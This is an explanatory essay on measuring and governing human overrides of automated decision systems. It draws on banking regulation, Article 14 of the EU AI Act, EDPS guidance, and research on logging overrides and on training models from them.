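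The right floor depends on how often the system is wrong. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, an operator who overrides 5% to stay above the floor is mistaken in at least four out of five overrides. If it is wrong in 30% of cases and operators have the information to notice, an override rate of 6% is above the floor but still worryingly low.

Low counts are also unreliable. An operator whose long-run override rate is 5% has a 36% chance of making no overrides in her next 20 cases. Both guides partly allow for this by referring to persistently low rates. *Override Rate Analysis* also recommends breaking the rate down by operator and basing the expected range on the system's documented accuracy and the kind of decision. This approach is sounder than the percentages the guide gives. A rate below the expected range is then a reason to test for overreliance, for example with planted errors, but doesn't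 establish it.

### Banking rules in Europe and the United States

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is the law that comes closest to requiring override scores. It applies to banks that use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need. A bank must document when staff may override a rating and who is responsible for each override. It must then analyse how the overridden loans performed, both overall and for each responsible person. The article sets no limit on the override rate. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reproduces the article in a published answer to a bank's question.

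The bank that put the question described its own test, under which overrides distort the ratings if the actual default rate is lower than the system's forecast but higher than the forecast after the override. Suppose analysts move some borrowers from a grade with a 4% chance of default to one with a 1% chance, and 3% default. The analysts were right that the system was too pessimistic, but they went too far. Their overrides also scored worse than the system, because 3% is closer to 4% than to 1%. If 2% had defaulted, the overrides would have scored better than the system, but the bank's test would still have found a distortion. The test therefore identifies overrides that went too far, but it doesn't show whether the bank would have been better off without them.

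Defaults are so rare that it may not be possible to judge a single analyst. In the example with 3% defaulting, her loss would reach two standard errors only after about 4,700 independent overrides.

The EBA's answer also says that banks should generally set each grade's default probability using the grades borrowers had after any overrides. Suppose 900 borrowers in a grade default at a rate of 1%, and another 100, whom analysts moved into it, default at 3%. The grade's overall default rate is 1.2%. Using that figure makes the bank's forecasts right on average but spreads the analysts' error over everyone in the grade, so the bank still needs to examine the overrides separately to find that error.

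American regulators treated overrides as evidence about the model. Their guidance, first issued in 2011 and included in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. Under the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision. This is sound advice for Kira's record, but for Jonas's the passage offers only the general instruction to analyse performance.

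On 17 April 2026 the regulators published a revised version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which no longer has a passage on overrides. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and says this helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model's design relies heavily on it. The replaced text therefore gives American banks more specific instructions on scoring overrides than the current one does. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

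### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of decisions, including hiring. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any given case. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. *Article 14* does not set a minimum or maximum override rate.

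Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

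Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, complain that the Act imposes detailed duties with little guidance on how to carry them out. Limits on override rates have helped to fill this gap. Standard Intelligence goes too far in calling the override rate a direct measure of whether oversight under Article 14 works in practice. Article 14 is about whether people can notice a bad output and reverse it, and operators who can do this will still rarely override a system that is rarely wrong.

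*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), proposes a better standard, though it doesn't offer a legal interpretation. It defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions and as effective if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes. An organisation can check the accuracy part of this standard by scoring each override against the forecast it replaced, but not by using the override rate.

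### When a rate crosses its limit

Before anyone speaks to the operator, an analyst can rule out some innocent explanations:

1. Check whether chance could explain it. A dispatcher with a long-run rate of 8% will exceed 10% on about one day in eight if she reviews 200 parcels a day, even if her overrides are independent of one another.
2. Look for a change in the cases, the cut-off or the model. Any of these can move the rate without a change in the operator's judgement.
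3. Compare operators who handle similar cases. If twelve dispatchers all go from 8% to 14% in the same week, the likeliest cause is the model or the world. If one does, it is more likely to be her or her route.
4. Split the overrides by direction, kind of case and stated reason.

The response should then depend on both the override rate and mean D. In this table, "help" and "hurt" mean that the confidence interval for mean D excludes zero.

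| Override rate | Overrides help (D below zero) | Too early to tell | Overrides hurt (D above zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the expected range | Check for overreliance, because she may be leaving other good corrections unmade. | Check for overreliance without waiting for more overrides. | Coach her on these cases, and check for overreliance as well. |
| Within the range | Leave her alone, and collect her reasons for the next version of the model. | Keep scoring. | Coach her. |
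| Above the range | Repair the model. | Read her reasons and check the model for drift. | Check whether her costs differ from the firm's. If they don't, narrow her discretion. |

The bottom right cell usually matters most, because the rate multiplies the damage.

Coaching has to match the kind of error an operator makes. An operator who can tell which parcels are risky but exaggerates the risk should make smaller changes, not fewer. If an operator's changes are unrelated to outcomes, they should make fewer of them.

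Narrowing an operator's discretion works best when it is done by type of case. Suppose a dispatcher has 50 overrides with a mean D of +0.04. In ten of them she cited a road closure, and these average −0.20, while the other 40 average +0.10. Ending all her overrides would remove the four points of squared error added by the 40, but would also lose the two points saved by the ten. Allowing her to override only when she can name a closure would remove the four points and keep the saving. The firm should test this rule on new overrides, because any record can be split in some way that looks good by chance.

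Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, a firm that uses a high-risk system in the EU will have less room to restrict overrides. A hard cap would be difficult to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to overrule the system in any particular situation. Requiring a written reason or a quick second opinion should be easier to defend.

To repair the model, the firm first needs to know why the operator overrides it. Suppose the model gives parcels near some roadworks a 0.20 chance of being late, a dispatcher raises them to 0.50, and half are late. Her mean D is −0.09. The firm then adds the council's roadworks calendar to the model, which now gives such parcels 0.45. If she still enters 0.50 and half are still late, her mean D moves to −0.0025. Her score has changed because the model improved, not because her forecasts got worse.

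The firm also needs to confirm that the repair worked. The 2011 guidance recommends running the old and the adjusted models side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. For an override log, that means scoring the old forecast, the new forecast and the operator's forecast on the same parcels, none of which were used to build the new model.

### What the log has to record

These checks are possible only if the firm records the right facts when the operator decides. Most of them are impossible to reconstruct later.

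| Field | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Every reviewed case, including acceptances | To calculate the rate and the effect on the whole record |
| Time of the decision, and time the system made its forecast | To separate better judgement from newer information |
| System forecast, recommendation, cut-off and model version | To score against what the operator replaced |
| The data the system used | To test whether the operator knew something more |
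| Operator forecast and final action | To tell a different belief from a different cut-off |
| Whether the operator saw the system's forecast before making her own | To measure reliance |
| Whether she changed an input or the result | To catch overrides that don't look like overrides |
| Reason, from a short list plus a free comment | To choose between coaching and repair |
| Operator, and anyone who approved the override | To analyse results by person, as EU banks must |
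| Shared cause, such as a storm | To avoid counting one judgement forty times |
| Outcome, and the date it became known | To calculate D |
| Whether the decision could have hidden or changed the outcome | To know which scores to trust |

The field for inputs is easy to forget. A loan officer who can't override a score may be able to raise the applicant's recorded income until the score passes. The log would then show that she accepted the system's forecast, when in effect she had set it herself. The EBA treats changes to inputs and outputs separately for a related reason. When a bank replaces its model, a corrected input may still be useful to the new one, but a changed rating may have no equivalent on the new scale.

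The list of reasons should include ones that don't criticise the system, such as a clinic's protocol or a lack of time. Operators have to choose a reason before they know the outcome, or they will tend to pick the one that makes them look best.

### How people respond to scrutiny

Scoring operators can change the behaviour being scored. EDPS, warning about a common assumption, says operators may decline to override because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

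Mean D can improve even when this kind of caution does harm. Suppose a team overrides 10% of forecasts with a mean D of −0.03, which lowers the firm's Brier score by 0.003. The firm then starts publishing individual scores, and the team makes only its safest overrides. The override rate falls to 2%, mean D improves to −0.08, and every dispatcher's average looks better. But the overrides now lower the firm's Brier score by only 0.0016, a little over half as much as before. The firm has to track the effect across all reviewed cases to notice the loss.

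Operators can easily meet limits on the override rate without improving anything, because they control how many forecasts they override. A dispatcher who needs to reach a minimum of 5% can change a few forecasts from 0.30 to 0.31. One who is close to the maximum can accept a forecast that she knows is wrong.

Elections provide some evidence of how outside pressure affects judges. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, judges followed detention recommendations more often just before an election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. A court that judged its oversight by agreement with the algorithm would have recorded an improvement before the election, although pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

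This is weaker evidence about paired scores than about public pressure in general. Voters are likely to punish a judge for one notorious release, while a paired score counts every case and gives credit for good overrides. We can't tell from these elections whether operators respond better to such a score. The firm can make a good response more likely by using the scores first to repair the model and coach operators, and by rewarding the effect of overrides across the whole record.

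### Overrides as training data

Developers may also be tempted to train the next version of the system on the override log. Singh and colleagues, who work at a healthcare company, propose treating each override as an expert's preference for one action over another. Language models are already trained on such preferences.

A system that learns from overrides can mistake the operators' limits for facts about patients. Singh and colleagues give the example of a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 doctors override the recommendation because they have never started a patient on the drug and don't trust themselves to do it, a simple learning system will rate the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. They call this suppression bias. Acceptances can mislead too, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought provides almost no information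 about whether any of them is right.

Their remedy has two parts. The first is to sort overrides by cause and use each kind differently:

| Cause of the override | What the developers should do with it |
|---|---|
| The clinician knew something the system didn't | Add that kind of information to the system's data |
| The clinician disagreed on the same facts | Use it to change what the system recommends |
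| Lack of time or staff | Leave it out |
| The clinic's own protocol | Teach the system about the protocol |
| Lack of skill or confidence | Offer the clinician training or support |

The second part is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. In the proposed formula, the chance that a clinician prefers action A to action B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β rises with the clinician's skill at that kind of decision. Suppose one action is better than the other by one unit, and nobody knows which. An override by a clinician with a β of 3 multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by about 20. With a β of 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.6.

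Weighting may not be enough without the sorting, because the formula treats a lack of skill as random error, while the 35 hesitant doctors all err in the same direction. Even with a β of 0.5 each, their overrides would outweigh 15 acceptances by doctors with a β of 1. The sorting is also difficult because the software has to infer each cause. If it judged skill partly by how often a doctor agreed with it, it would learn to ignore the doctors best placed to correct it.

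Where outcomes are visible and the decision doesn't affect them, a firm can avoid most of this by training its model on outcomes instead of overrides. The delivery firm should train its model on the actual deliveries near the roadworks, half of which were late, rather than on the 0.50 the dispatcher entered. Her override is still valuable because it led the firm to look at roadworks.

Lenders can't do this so easily, since their overrides also decide which outcomes they see. The FDIC chapter warns that overrides can seriously compromise later checks of a scoring model. Suppose 20% of applicants with low scores would default, but a good loan officer approves only a few of them, of whom 8% default. A bank that checks its model on approved loans will see the 8% default rate, and her skill will make the model seem to overestimate the risk of low scorers. If the bank then lowers the cut-off to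 admit all of them, 20% will default. It can avoid this mistake only if the log shows which loans she approved.
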